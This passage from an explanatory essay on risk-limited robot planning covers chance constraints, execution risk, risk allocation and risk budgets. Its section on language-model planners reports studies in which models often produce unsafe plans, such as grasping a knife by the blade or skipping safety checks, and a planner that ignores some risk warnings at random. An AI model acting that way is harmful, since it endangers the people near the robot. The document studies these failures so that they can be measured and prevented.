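The alternative is to put the threshold on the whole state, meaning an assignment of true or false to every fact. A single state will rarely have a probability of 0.95, and even the most likely state in the ten-fact example has a probability of only 0.60. *Conformant probabilistic planning* instead means finding a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability, θ. The sequence doesn't have to work in every state, and the robot doesn't have to know which state it is in. Azran and colleagues credit Taig and Brafman (2013) with proving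 that this is equivalent to finding a set of states whose probabilities add up to at least θ, together with one plan that works in all of them.

### RoVLaP, step by step

RoVLaP, the system of Azran and colleagues, applies this idea to a robot with a camera. For each fact, it reads the probabilities that its vision-language model gives to the answers "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the image doesn't show whether the fact is true. If "null" is the most likely answer, the system records 0.5. Otherwise it divides the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false", so 0.6 for "true" and 0.2 for "false" give 0.75. The system includes "null" because these models mostly learn from questions that the image answers, so their probabilities for hidden objects are unreliable.

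The system combines these probabilities with its earlier beliefs and multiplies them as if the facts were independent. It gives zero weight to impossible combinations, such as an object being in two places at once, and rescales the rest.

Suppose the robot believes that the path to the shelf is clear with probability 0.9 and that the book is in its gripper with probability 0.7. There are four possible states:

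| Path clear | Book in gripper | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| No | No | 0.03 | 1.00 |

RoVLaP finds the smallest set of states whose total probability reaches θ. It starts with the most likely state, generates others by changing one fact at a time, and keeps adding the most likely remaining state. With θ = 0.85, it stops after two states, with a total of 0.90. The plan may therefore rely on the path being clear, but it must work whether or not the book is in the gripper. With θ = 0.95, the set would include the third state, in which the path is blocked and the book is in the gripper, so the plan would have to work in that state too.

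In this example, a threshold of 0.85 on each fact gives the same answer as θ = 0.85, since the first fact passes and the second fails. The two rules differ when there are more facts. With ten independent facts at 0.95, a threshold of 0.85 on each would let the plan rely on all ten. With θ = 0.85, RoVLaP would need nine states: the one in which every fact is true and eight in which exactly one fact is false. The plan would have to work if any one of those eight facts were false, but it could rely on the other two, which would be chosen arbitrarily because all ten facts are equally probable. At θ = 0.95, RoVLaP would need 33 of the 1,024 possible states.

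A separate program then looks for a plan that works in every state in the set. In one of Azran and colleagues' examples, a radio behind the gripper makes it look as if the robot is holding a book. The robot first tries to place the book on the shelf, then goes to the book, grasps it and places it on the shelf. If the gripper was empty at the start, the first placing action has no effect. In either case the gripper is empty before the grasp, so the plan works without the robot finding out whether it was holding the book.

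RoVLaP updates its beliefs from a new image after every action. It makes a new plan if

- the next action's preconditions don't hold in every state in the set;
- the set's total probability, after accounting for the actions taken, has fallen below θ;
- the plan has ended and the belief that the goal holds is still below θ.

A vision-language model can change its answer sharply from one image to the next, so a robot that replanned at every surprise would replan constantly. The second condition is met only when contrary evidence is strong or persistent enough to lower the accumulated belief. RoVLaP uses only what the camera captures along the way, and Azran and colleagues leave deliberate sensing to future work. A robot whose belief is too low therefore can't choose to take another look, whereas one using Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's system could.

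If no plan works for the whole set, RoVLaP searches for the largest θ at which a plan exists and uses that plan, so θ is a target rather than a limit. A designer who wanted a limit would have to set a minimum θ below which the robot stops or asks for help.

RoVLaP can also miss a safer plan because it plans for only the most likely states. Suppose θ is 0.70 and the only workable plans need the book to be in the gripper. A plan that works whether or not the path is clear would succeed with probability 0.70, the combined probability of the first and third states. But RoVLaP looks for a plan that works in the first and second states, finds none, and lowers θ until only the first state is left. It may then choose a plan that also needs the path to be clear, which succeeds with probability only 0.63.

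### The safety theorem and the household tests

Azran and colleagues call an action unsafe if the planner has not verified its preconditions. They prove that if a planner always plans for the single most likely state, its probability of taking an unsafe action exceeds RoVLaP's by at least θ minus the probability of that state. In the two-fact example, the difference is at least 0.85 − 0.63 = 0.22. Under the theorem's definitions, the actual probabilities are 0.37 for the single-state planner and 0.10 for RoVLaP, a difference of 0.27.

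The proof assumes that the belief is correct, so it doesn't cover errors in the vision-language model's probabilities, which a later section discusses. It also counts every state outside the planned set as unsafe. This can exaggerate RoVLaP's advantage, because a plan made for one state may also work in others. If the single-state plan would have worked whether or not the book was in the gripper, it would fail no more often than RoVLaP's. "Unsafe" here means only that an action's preconditions aren't met. Trying to grasp a book that is out of reach is unsafe in this sense, but putting a knife down next to a child is unsafe only if the action's preconditions require the child to be absent.

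A second theorem guarantees that the set contains the true state if the differences between belief and truth, added up over all the facts, come to less than θ. Truth counts as 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one. When both facts in the example are true, the differences are 0.1 and 0.3, so the condition holds easily. With twenty true facts, each believed with probability 0.95, the differences add up to 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

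Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on ViPlan-HH, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, with GPT-4.1 as the vision-language model. The robot had one arm and a camera that showed only part of the home. They removed the information about hidden objects that the original benchmark supplied. They compared RoVLaP with two other methods. In the first, the model proposes actions directly from the image. In the second, the model labels each fact true or false, and an ordinary planner treats the labels as certain.

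| Difficulty | Method | Tasks completed | First plan valid | Planner calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Model proposes actions | 20.0% | 46.7% | 7.3 |
| Simple | True-or-false labels | 40.0% | 40.0% | 4.4 |
| Simple | RoVLaP | 86.7% | 66.7% | 2.3 |
| Medium | Model proposes actions | 7.1% | 0.0% | 15.0 |
| Medium | True-or-false labels | 21.4% | 50.0% | 6.4 |
| Medium | RoVLaP | 57.1% | 50.0% | 1.5 |
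| Hard | Model proposes actions | 33.3% | 11.1% | 17.4 |
| Hard | True-or-false labels | 0.0% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| Hard | RoVLaP | 66.7% | 22.2% | 1.9 |

RoVLaP completed the most tasks at every difficulty level. But on medium and hard tasks, its first plans were valid no more often than those made with true-or-false labels, so its advantage there must come from what happened after the first plan. One likely reason is that it combines evidence from several images instead of using only the latest one.

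The table doesn't test the safety theorem, because it measures completion and planning effort, not how often the robot took an unsafe action. Azran and colleagues also don't state the value of θ or the number of runs. The percentages match 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard runs, which would make the hard result six successes out of nine. They also left out groups of tasks on which the planner sometimes never finished.

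### Language-model planners without an explicit belief

A language model that proposes actions directly has no explicit belief to compare with a threshold. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how safely 23 such models plan. They built 12,279 tasks from hospital injury records, a database of social norms and existing household benchmarks. A language model drafted the tasks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that passed the automatic checks. The main comparison used 1,044 tasks that had proved difficult for a panel of seven models, two of which were also among the 23.

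Each model received the available actions, the goal and a full description of the situation, including facts such as "a child is near the table". It wasn't told which actions were dangerous in which circumstances. A program then checked whether the plan reached the goal and whether it triggered a danger. Five models produced valid plans for more than 90% of the tasks:

| Model | Valid plans, share of all tasks | Unsafe plans, share of valid plans |
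|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking mode | 99.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 51.8% |

For eight of the ten models with mid-range planning ability, 59% to 69% of valid plans were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model avoided danger, whether or not its plan would work. Across 18 open models, this rate stayed between 38% and 57%, while the share of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were chosen to be hard, so the percentages are not estimates for current models or everyday use.

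Zhang and colleagues give examples of skipped safety checks but report no overall rate for them. In one example, a kitchen robot adds salt without first checking how salty the dish is. The study's supplement, *DESPITE*, works through a task in which a robot must throw away a knife. The safe plan takes five steps, including detecting the handle before grasping it, while the unsafe plan takes four and grasps the blade. In general, the models found tasks harder to do safely when the safe plan needed more extra steps, but not noticeably harder to complete.

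The models had all the relevant facts, so uncertainty did not cause these failures, and an explicit belief would not prevent them by itself. A symbolic planner given the same description of the knife task and looking for the shortest plan would also grasp the blade, because the action's preconditions do not forbid it. A confidence threshold can protect only against hazards represented in the planner's model.

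Planners can also fail to account for hazards that are out of view. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, give the example of a robot that sees a power strip beside a plant, looks elsewhere, and later waters the plant as if the strip were not there. They tested planners based on GPT-4o with a single camera on the robot. The basic planner completed 59% of tasks but none of them safely. Adding a language model that checked each action for risks raised completion to 75% and safe completion to 21%. Giving the checker a stored record of objects seen earlier raised these rates to 79% and 59%. The rates are averages over four kinds of hazard. Every rate for a single kind is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably only a handful of tasks of each kind.

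The stored record has no probabilities, so an object is either in it or not. The system's adjustable caution setting, η, is the probability that the planner follows a warning from the risk checker. Li and colleagues added it so that the planner and the checker could not block each other indefinitely. Like RoVLaP's search for a lower θ, it lets the robot continue when it would otherwise stop for safety, but at random. At η = 0.9, the planner ignores one warning in ten on average, however likely or serious the danger is.

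## From one decision to a whole mission

A planner that follows each warning with probability 0.9 has a 93% chance of ignoring at least one of 25 warnings. Risk also accumulates when a planner applies a confidence threshold to many crossings, as it does when the threshold applies to many facts in one plan. If a robot crosses a patch of floor whenever its belief that the patch is safe is at least 0.99, each crossing can carry a risk of 1%. Over 25 independent crossings at that risk, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%.

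A limit on the risk of each decision limits the risk of the whole mission only if the designer knows how many risky decisions the mission will contain. In *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), Ono and Williams use a racing car to explain the difference between individual and joint chance constraints. An individual constraint limits the probability that the car hits a wall at one moment, while a joint constraint limits the probability that it crashes anywhere between start and finish. Individual constraints are easier to compute with, but Ono and Williams consider joint constraints more natural for operators.

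### The chance-constrained POMDP

A *chance-constrained POMDP* makes the limit on the whole mission part of the planning problem. It adds a set of failures, F, and a risk limit, Δ, to an ordinary POMDP. In the version that Moss and colleagues use, F contains pairs of states and actions, such as crossing when the patch is unsafe. Given an initial belief, the planner looks for the policy that will

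maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to Pr( (sₜ, aₜ) is in F for some t ) ≤ Δ.

The first line is the expected total reward, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. The probability in the second line is the execution risk. It covers everything the planner is uncertain about, including the hidden state, the outcomes of actions and future sensor readings.

The discount applies only to the rewards, so a failure counts in full whether it happens on the first step or the thousandth. In a mission with no end, if the risk of each further step, given survival so far, stays above some fixed positive amount, the execution risk approaches 1 and the robot cannot meet any limit below 1. The robot must eventually be able to stop somewhere safe, or the designer must set the limit for a fixed number of steps.

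The designer also has to decide what counts as a failure. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, plan the speed of a self-driving truck and count a collision only if the truck is moving. Under this definition, the planner can always reach a safe state by braking, but it also treats stopping in another vehicle's path as free of risk.

In the single-patch problem, fixed belief thresholds were optimal because the belief contained everything that mattered to the decision. Under a mission limit, the decision also depends on how much risk the policy takes elsewhere, so two robots with the same belief about the next patch may have to act differently. In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) identify this dependence as the reason such problems are hard to solve at scale, even when the planner can see the whole state.

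### Execution risk, one step at a time

A planner could calculate execution risk by listing every possible course of the mission and adding up the probabilities of those that fail, but the list grows enormously with each step. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) systematically derives execution risk for POMDPs and presents a search algorithm that uses it. A mission can fail in two ways: it fails now, or it survives now and fails later. Its risk is therefore the immediate risk, plus the probability of surviving now times the expected later risk.

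Let b be the current belief, r(b) the probability it gives to the robot being in a failure state, and a the action that the policy picks. The execution risk e(b) is then

e(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σₒ Pr(o | a, b̃) · e(b̃ₒ).

Here b̃ is the belief *given that the robot has survived*. The planner computes it by setting the probability of every failure state to zero and scaling up the others until they add to one. The sum is over each observation o that the robot might receive after action a, and b̃ₒ is b̃ updated for that action and observation. At the end of the mission there is no later risk, so e(b) = r(b), and the planner can work backwards from there. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, write the same recursion in terms of the probability of staying safe.

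For the single floor patch, suppose the robot takes one reading, then crosses if the reading is "safe" and goes round otherwise. Taking the reading carries no risk. The reading is "safe" with probability 0.71, and crossing then fails with probability 0.042. It is "unsafe" with probability 0.29, and going round never fails. The execution risk is 0.71 × 0.042 + 0.29 × 0, or 0.03, which matches the earlier calculation.

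### Survival as evidence

The recursion uses b̃ for the later steps because the robot can learn something about the dangers ahead from having survived so far. Suppose a robot with no sensor has to cross two patches, each safe with probability 0.9. If the patches are independent, the robot learns nothing about the second by crossing the first. The immediate risk is 0.1, the later risk given survival is also 0.1, and the execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19.

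Now suppose that both patches lie on the same hidden ground, so either both are safe or neither is. The first crossing still fails with probability 0.1, but if the robot gets across, the second patch must be safe too. The execution risk is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. A planner that still used 0.1 for the second patch would calculate a risk of 0.19 and reject the mission under a limit of Δ = 0.15, although the true risk is within the limit.

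Crossing one patch safely can also raise the probability that the next is unsafe. Suppose that at most one of the two patches is unsafe, and that each has a 0.1 chance of being unsafe. After a safe first crossing, the probability that the second patch is unsafe rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The execution risk over both crossings is 0.20.

Moss and colleagues assume that the two failures are independent and combine the immediate risk p and the later risk p′ as p + (1 − p)p′. The formula is exact even without that assumption if p′ is the later risk given survival. If p′ ignores survival, the formula gives 0.19 in all three versions of the two-patch mission. It can then overstate the risk considerably, as it does for patches on the same ground, but it can understate the risk of two steps by at most pp′, which is 0.01 here.

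Shared causes lower the risk of this mission because the robot needs both patches to be safe, but they raise the risk of a plan that relies on a backup. In Goldman and Boddy's ski trip example, the traveller needed only one of two roads to be open, and treating the roads as independent made the plan look safer than it was. A designer therefore can't assume that treating events as independent is cautious.

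Survival also changes what the robot should expect its sensor to report. Suppose the robot on shared ground crosses the first patch and then reads the second with the usual 80% sensor. Given that the robot survived the crossing, the reading will be "safe" with probability 0.8. Without conditioning on survival, the probability is 0.74, because it includes the cases in which the ground is bad and the robot has already fallen. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that the usual reward calculation uses the unconditioned distribution while the risk calculation uses the one conditioned on survival, so a planner has to keep track of both.

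The risk calculation uses the belief b̃, which doesn't always replace the robot's actual belief. A robot will notice if it falls through a floor, but it may not notice if it cracks a wheel. It should therefore continue to allow for a cracked wheel when it decides what to do, even though the calculation of execution risk counts the mission as failed once the wheel cracks and ignores what happens afterward.

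The probability of survival can only stay the same or fall as a mission gets longer. Zhitnikov and Indelman regard this as a drawback of chance constraints, because each step must be much safer than the mission as a whole. With Δ = 0.05 and 25 equally risky, independent steps, each step has to be 99.8% safe. They propose a constraint that instead compares the probability of safety in each future belief with a threshold, so it doesn't tighten as the mission gets longer. But a threshold of 0.99 at each of 25 steps can still permit the 22% risk of failure from the start of this section. The chance constraint is harder to meet over a long mission because the mission is more dangerous.

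### The union bound

The recursion requires a model of how the dangers are related, and the designer may not have one. Adding up the separate failure probabilities still gives an upper limit, as it did for the ten facts in a plan. This rule is the *union bound*, also known as Boole's inequality:

Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B).

The inequality holds however the failures are related, because the sum counts any case in which both occur twice. For 25 crossings with a 1% risk each, the bound is 25%. How close that is to the truth depends on what the patches have in common:

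| Relation between the 25 patches | Probability of at least one failure | Expected number of unsafe patches |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same ground | 1% | 0.25 |
| Independent | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| At most one is unsafe | 25% | 0.25 |

To keep the mission within Δ = 0.05, the designer can give each crossing a limit of 0.05/25, or 0.2%. If the patches are independent, the mission then fails with probability 4.9%, close to the bound of 5%. If they are all on the same ground, the true risk is 0.2%, and the robot may have refused many crossings that the mission limit would have permitted. The bound also gives no information when the sum is above 1, as it would be for 150 crossings at 1% each.

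### Dividing up the risk

The simplest division gives every crossing an equal share, but the union bound requires only that the shares add up to no more than Δ. *Risk allocation* means choosing the shares. Ono and Williams treat risk as a scarce resource that the planner should use where it improves the mission most.

Suppose that a robot has a risk limit of 4% and must get past two patches. It can go round either patch at no risk, cross near the edge at 2% risk, or cross the middle at 4% risk. Crossing saves time compared with going round:

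| | Near the edge (2% risk) | Across the middle (4% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| First patch | 3 minutes saved | 10 minutes saved |
| Second patch | 2 minutes saved | 3 minutes saved |

With an equal split, the robot crosses near the edge both times and saves 5 minutes. If it uses the whole 4% on the first patch and goes round the second, it saves 10 minutes within the same limit. Using it all on the second patch would save only 3. When the planner can divide risk into any amounts, and each extra bit of risk helps less than the one before, the best division is the one where a little more risk would help equally at every place that receives any.

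Allocation can concentrate danger in one place. If people work below the first patch but not below the second, a limit on the total risk still allows all of it to fall on them. A designer who cares about who bears the risk needs a separate limit for the first patch.

Ono and Williams developed their method for vehicles whose position errors follow a normal distribution. The vehicle could in principle drift any distance, so the planner can't rule out hitting a wall. But it can turn each share of the risk into a safety margin, which is the minimum distance between the planned path and the wall. If the standard deviation of the error is 10 cm, a risk of 0.25% requires a margin of 28 cm, and a risk of 2.5% requires 20 cm. Once the planner has fixed the shares, what remains is an ordinary optimisation problem in which each wall is thickened by its safety margin.

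The remaining problem is to find good shares. Ono and Williams's planner starts with equal shares and then repeats the following steps:

1. Find the best path for the current margins.
2. Identify where the path runs right up against a margin and where it has room to spare.
3. Where there is room to spare, reduce the share part of the way towards the risk that the path actually takes there.
4. Divide the freed risk equally among the places where the path is against a margin.

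The planner stops when the path no longer improves noticeably, or when either all or none of the margins restrict the path. No round can make the path worse. Step 3 leaves the current path available because it only thickens walls that the path wasn't close to, and step 4 only adds options.

For example, suppose a mission has a limit of 5% and 20 possible collisions, only two of which restrict the path. An equal split gives each a share of 0.25% and a margin of 28 cm. If the planner reduces the other 18 shares to 0.01%, their margins widen to 37 cm, which makes no difference if the path is a metre from those walls. The two tight places can then have 2.4% each, and their margins shrink to 20 cm. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a student introduction with the same title as the original paper, return to the racing car to illustrate the method. The car can save time by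 passing close to the inside of a bend, but it gains nothing by driving close to a wall on a straight.

Ono and Williams tested the method on 237 random problems with Δ = 0.05 and 20 constraints. The planner had to use as little control effort as possible:

| Method | Control effort | Computing time | Actual probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.091 | 0.33 s | 3.8% |
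| General-purpose optimiser for the shares | 0.098 | 26.4 s | 1.8% |
| Random sampling of possible errors | 0.096 | 212 s | 2.8% |
| A single cautious bound (ellipsoidal relaxation) | 0.350 | 0.05 s | below 0.001% |

The cautious bound was the fastest method, but its paths stayed so far inside the limit that they took almost four times as much effort. Iterative risk allocation came closest to using the full 5%. It probably fell short because a vehicle that has drifted past a wall at one moment is likely to be past it at the next, and the union bound counts the two separately. The comparison leaves out equal shares, so it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from adjusting them. Iterative risk allocation isn't guaranteed to find the best allocation, but in these tests it was rarely worse than the general-purpose optimiser, and then only slightly.

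Fixed shares remained common because they keep the optimisation simple. According to *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), earlier work on steering both a vehicle's average path and the spread around it had assumed fixed shares, which gave a problem that standard solvers could handle. The paper instead adjusts all MN shares, one for each of M constraints at each of N time steps, using a similar two-stage iteration.

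### Replanning on a risk budget

Ono and Williams's planner chooses a complete sequence of controls in advance. Huang and colleagues compare this to moving through a changing environment with closed eyes. Uncertainty about other vehicles grows with every step the planner looks ahead, so the planner leaves wide gaps that later observations would have shown to be unnecessary. The usual remedy is *receding-horizon control*, in which the vehicle plans a short way ahead, takes the first step, observes the result and plans again.

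However, replanning can break the mission limit. Huang and colleagues give the example of a racetrack with two sharp bends. A car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first bend at 100 mph or the second at 90 mph, and no chance of crashing at either bend at 70 mph. The limit for the whole track is 10%. The first plan is to take the first bend at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph, which uses the full 10%. If the car survives the first bend, the planner replans with a new limit of 10% and chooses 90 mph for the second. Each plan met the limit when it was made, but the car's overall chance of crashing is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

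Longer missions can exceed the limit by more. Suppose a mission has 100 steps and a limit of 1%, and the planner looks 10 steps ahead. Limiting each plan to 0.1% gives an average of 0.01% per step, which matches the mission limit, but the risks could still add up to 10% over 100 steps. They would do so if every plan put its full 0.1% on the first step and none on the later steps, which the planner would then replace before the vehicle reached them.

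Huang and colleagues solve this by tracking risk as it accumulates. They limit the probability of a collision within the first n steps to ρ + dn, where ρ is a fixed amount and d is an allowance for each step. A designer can set d to zero to limit the risk over a single task, or set ρ to zero to limit the rate of accidents.

The budget starts at ρ. At each step, the planner looks for the best plan whose estimated risks fit within what remains. The vehicle takes the plan's first action, and the planner subtracts that action's risk from the budget. The action's risk includes the risk of a collision at the next step and of an emergency stop from there, in case no acceptable plan exists by then. If no plan fits the budget, the vehicle brakes or stays where it is. The planner then adds d and repeats with the new observation. On the racetrack, the first bend would use the entire 10%, so the car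 would have to take the second at 70 mph.

The proof of the limit uses the union bound and assumes that the initial problem has a solution, that braking stops the vehicle within a known number of steps, and that the probabilities are correct. The planner subtracts the risk of an emergency stop at every step, even though it rarely makes one, so this accounting tends to overstate the risk.

The account is also stricter than the chance constraint, because it applies to every course of events instead of to their average. On the single floor patch, a chance constraint of 0.04 lets the robot read once and cross after a "safe" result, but a budget of 0.04 rules out that crossing, whose risk is 0.042. The next section discusses whether a limit should apply again after each observation.

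In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues simulated a vehicle at a T-junction while another vehicle turned left. The limit was 1%, and each planner made 1,000 runs:

| Planner | Collision rate | Navigation cost |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replanning with a new limit each time | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replanning on the assumption that the most likely observations will occur | 1.5% | 23.87 |
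| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The risk-budget planner used all the risk the limit permitted. Huang and colleagues present this as a success, since the planner was neither unsafe nor too cautious. But compared with replanning under a new limit each time, it had about ten times as many collisions and a cost only 0.6% lower. A chance constraint treats risks of 0.1% and 1% the same when both are within the limit, so the planner will choose the larger risk for almost any reduction in cost.

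The evidence that the third planner broke the limit is weaker than the table suggests. With a true collision rate of exactly 1%, chance alone would produce 15 or more collisions in 1,000 runs about one time in twelve. However, Huang and colleagues found that this planner's estimated risk sometimes exceeded the budget. Replanning with a new limit each time had a low collision rate, which they attribute to the method being cautious in practice, because each plan assumes that no further observations will arrive. The junction had only one risky moment, and the method could still exceed the limit on a route with several, like the racetrack.

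The second experiment had three vehicles and a limit of one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate to roughly one collision per year of operation, similar to the rate for human drivers in trailer yards. An oncoming truck would turn right with probability 0.7 and go straight with probability 0.3. The risk-budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than the cost of replanning with a new limit each time, a much larger gain than in the first experiment. None of the planners had a collision in 1,000 runs, but that is too few runs to test a limit of one in a million. Even a planner with a true collision rate of 0.2% would have no collisions in 1,000 runs about 13% of the time.

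Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real heavy truck, with simulated vehicles as obstacles. They set ρ to 0.00001 and d to 0.000001, and the truck stayed within its budget. Even a tiny allowance per step adds up over a long drive. At one step per second, d would add 0.36 percentage points to the permitted risk every hour. The truck replanned 20 times a second, and if each replanning counted as a step, d would add 7.2 percentage points an hour.

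### Limits on expected cost

A *constrained POMDP* limits a different quantity. It has a second function, C, which assigns a cost to each state and action, and the planner has to

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ c.

The limit c applies to the expected total cost, so some runs can far exceed it if enough others stay below it. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* contrasts this with its own stricter requirement, which every run must meet.

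A limit on expected total cost is equivalent to a limit on the probability of failure if the total cost is 1 in a run that fails and 0 in a run that doesn't, because the expected total cost then equals the probability of failure. This requires that each failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0, that costs are not discounted, and that either the run ends at the first failure or the planner counts only the first failure.

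If a run can contain several failures, the expected cost is the expected number of failures, which is never lower than the probability of at least one. Suppose the robot on the 25 patches can continue after a failure, perhaps because an unsafe patch only scratches it. The expected number of failures is 0.25 whether the patches are independent or all on the same ground, but the probability of at least one failure is 22% if they are independent and 1% if they are all on the same ground. Both missions exceed a limit of 0.05 on the expected number, but the mission on the same ground meets a limit of 0.05 on the probability.

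Limiting the expected number of failures is therefore a cautious substitute for limiting the probability of at least one failure. Tech Briefs describes how Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata used this substitution in work for NASA. They used risk allocation to divide a joint chance constraint and rewrote it as a limit on an expected sum, in which each failure counts as 1. A planner can add such a sum to its objective and solve the problem step by step with standard methods, which is much harder with the probability of at least one failure.

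When costs differ in size, an expected-cost limit and a chance constraint can't replace each other. An expected-cost limit of 1 point allows a robot to scrape its paint on every run, at a cost of 1 point each time, or to take a 1% chance of a 100-point crash. A chance constraint of 0.5% on crashes would allow the scrapes but forbid the 1% crash risk. But a chance constraint counts all failures equally, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 100 points the same as a 1% chance of losing 10,000. Expected cost suits quantities that add up, such as fuel or wear, while a chance constraint suits an event that ends the mission.

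Discounting the costs can hide a large risk late in the mission. With γ = 0.95, a failure after 50 steps counts as only 0.077 of a failure, so a limit of 0.01 on the discounted cost would allow a 13% chance of failing at that point. Moss and colleagues define execution risk without a discount, but their planner's estimate can multiply the later risk at each step by a discount factor. If that factor is below 1, the estimate understates the later risk, and a policy can appear to meet Δ when its probability of ever failing exceeds Δ.

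## When must the limit hold: at the start or at every belief?

A limit on the risk of a whole mission applies to the robot's initial belief. Each observation changes that belief, and with it the risk of carrying on, so the designer has to decide whether the limit must also hold for each new belief. If it only has to hold at the start, the best plan may send the robot into a danger it has just detected. But the robot may score higher by not making an observation if the limit must hold at every belief.

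Operations researchers faced this choice in the 1960s. In *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Kirby (1965) distinguished *total* chance constraints, which use probabilities calculated before the first period of a plan, from *conditional* ones, which account for what happened in earlier periods. They warned that some observations may make a conditional constraint impossible to satisfy. For example, a robot halfway across a floor may get a bad reading, after which going on and turning back are both riskier than the limit allows. Their conditional model lets the required probability depend on earlier observations, so a designer could relax the limit in such cases. *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming* examines in detail how earlier decisions and events should affect the constraints on later periods.

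### The rover and the two tunnels

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong when a limit applies only at the start. A rover must reach the end of one of two tunnels. Tunnel A earns a higher reward but has a 0.5 chance of being rocky, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's terrain sensor is right 80% of the time. The limit is an expected total cost of 5.

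Suppose the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A. The rover's belief that A is rocky rises to 0.8, so the expected cost of entering is 8. The optimal policy enters A anyway, even though the rover could take tunnel B at no cost. The policy also enters A after a "not rocky" reading, when the expected cost is 2. Each reading has a probability of 0.5, so the average expected cost is 5, and the policy meets the limit.

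Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*. In half of all runs, the rover chooses to exceed the cost limit even though it could stay within it. They attribute this to how the problem is defined, because any algorithm that solves the problem correctly will find this policy.

A chance constraint can have the same effect. Suppose that crossing the floor patch earns 10 points whether or not the patch is safe, so only the limit of Δ = 0.05 discourages failure. The robot's initial belief that the patch is safe is 0.85, and it takes one reading, which loses no points. Crossing after a "safe" reading earns 7.1 points on average and uses 0.03 of the 0.05 risk allowed. The remaining 0.02 lets the robot cross after one in six "unsafe" readings, which adds 0.48 points on average. The optimal policy after an "unsafe" reading is therefore to cross with probability 1/6, although the patch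 then has a 41% chance of giving way.

Optimal policies for constrained POMDPs often need this kind of randomisation. They mix a policy that exceeds the limit with one that meets it but collects less reward. Removing the die wouldn't solve the problem, because the rover's policy is deterministic and still enters the tunnel.

The behaviour also depends on the rewards. With the floor patch's original rewards, where a failure loses 90 points, crossing after an "unsafe" reading has an expected value of −31 points, and no optimal policy would cross. Self-destruction occurs when the rewards make the dangerous action attractive and only the limit prevents it.

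### Is the rover making a mistake?

An operator with a hundred rovers might defend the policy. About 50 rovers would get a "rocky" reading and 50 a "not rocky" one. If all of them enter tunnel A, about 40 of the first group and 10 of the second damage their wheels. The average cost is 5 per rover, which is what the operator agreed to. The operator already considered the bad readings when setting the limit, so getting one is no reason to change the plan.

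The objection is that the limit no longer bounds the risk to the rover that got the bad reading. Good readings for other rovers, or in runs that never happened, do not make that rover any safer. I find the operator's defence reasonable for a large fleet of cheap rovers, where the average is what matters. It is much weaker for a single expensive rover, and weaker still if a person is on board.

Replanning, which most robots do, also creates a practical difficulty. Ho and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the problem in which a rover that heads for tunnel A gets a reading on the way and can then choose again. Entering A regardless of the reading has an expected reward of 12 and an expected cost of 5. Choosing B at the start has an expected reward of 10 and, in this version, the same expected cost. The optimal plan is therefore to head for A. After a "rocky" reading, however, the expected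 cost of A rises to 8, so a rover that replans with the limit of 5 switches to B. In their tests, a planner that replanned in this way earned only 6.12 on average. It would have done better to choose B at the start, but it headed for A because it had planned to enter A regardless of the reading.

The mismatch arises because, under any mission limit, the right action depends on the risk the policy takes elsewhere, in this case after a "not rocky" reading that the rover didn't get. The limit therefore violates *Bellman's principle of optimality*. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is always optimal for the situation the robot has reached, so planners can solve a long problem by working backwards through shorter ones. Ho and colleagues note that researchers, including Haviv in 1996, had discussed similar violations in problems where the state is visible.

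### A limit that carries over

Their repair is the *recursively constrained POMDP*, which applies the limit at every belief the policy can reach and counts the cost already incurred. For every time t and every history hₜ that the policy can produce, it requires

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V_C(bₜ) ≤ c.

W(hₜ) is the expected cost of the actions so far, V_C(bₜ) is the expected cost from the current belief onward, γ is the discount factor and c is the limit. After a "rocky" reading, W is 0 and the expected cost of entering tunnel A is 8, so the rover must take tunnel B.

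A planner can treat the rule as a budget, d, that starts at c and changes after each action:

dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ.

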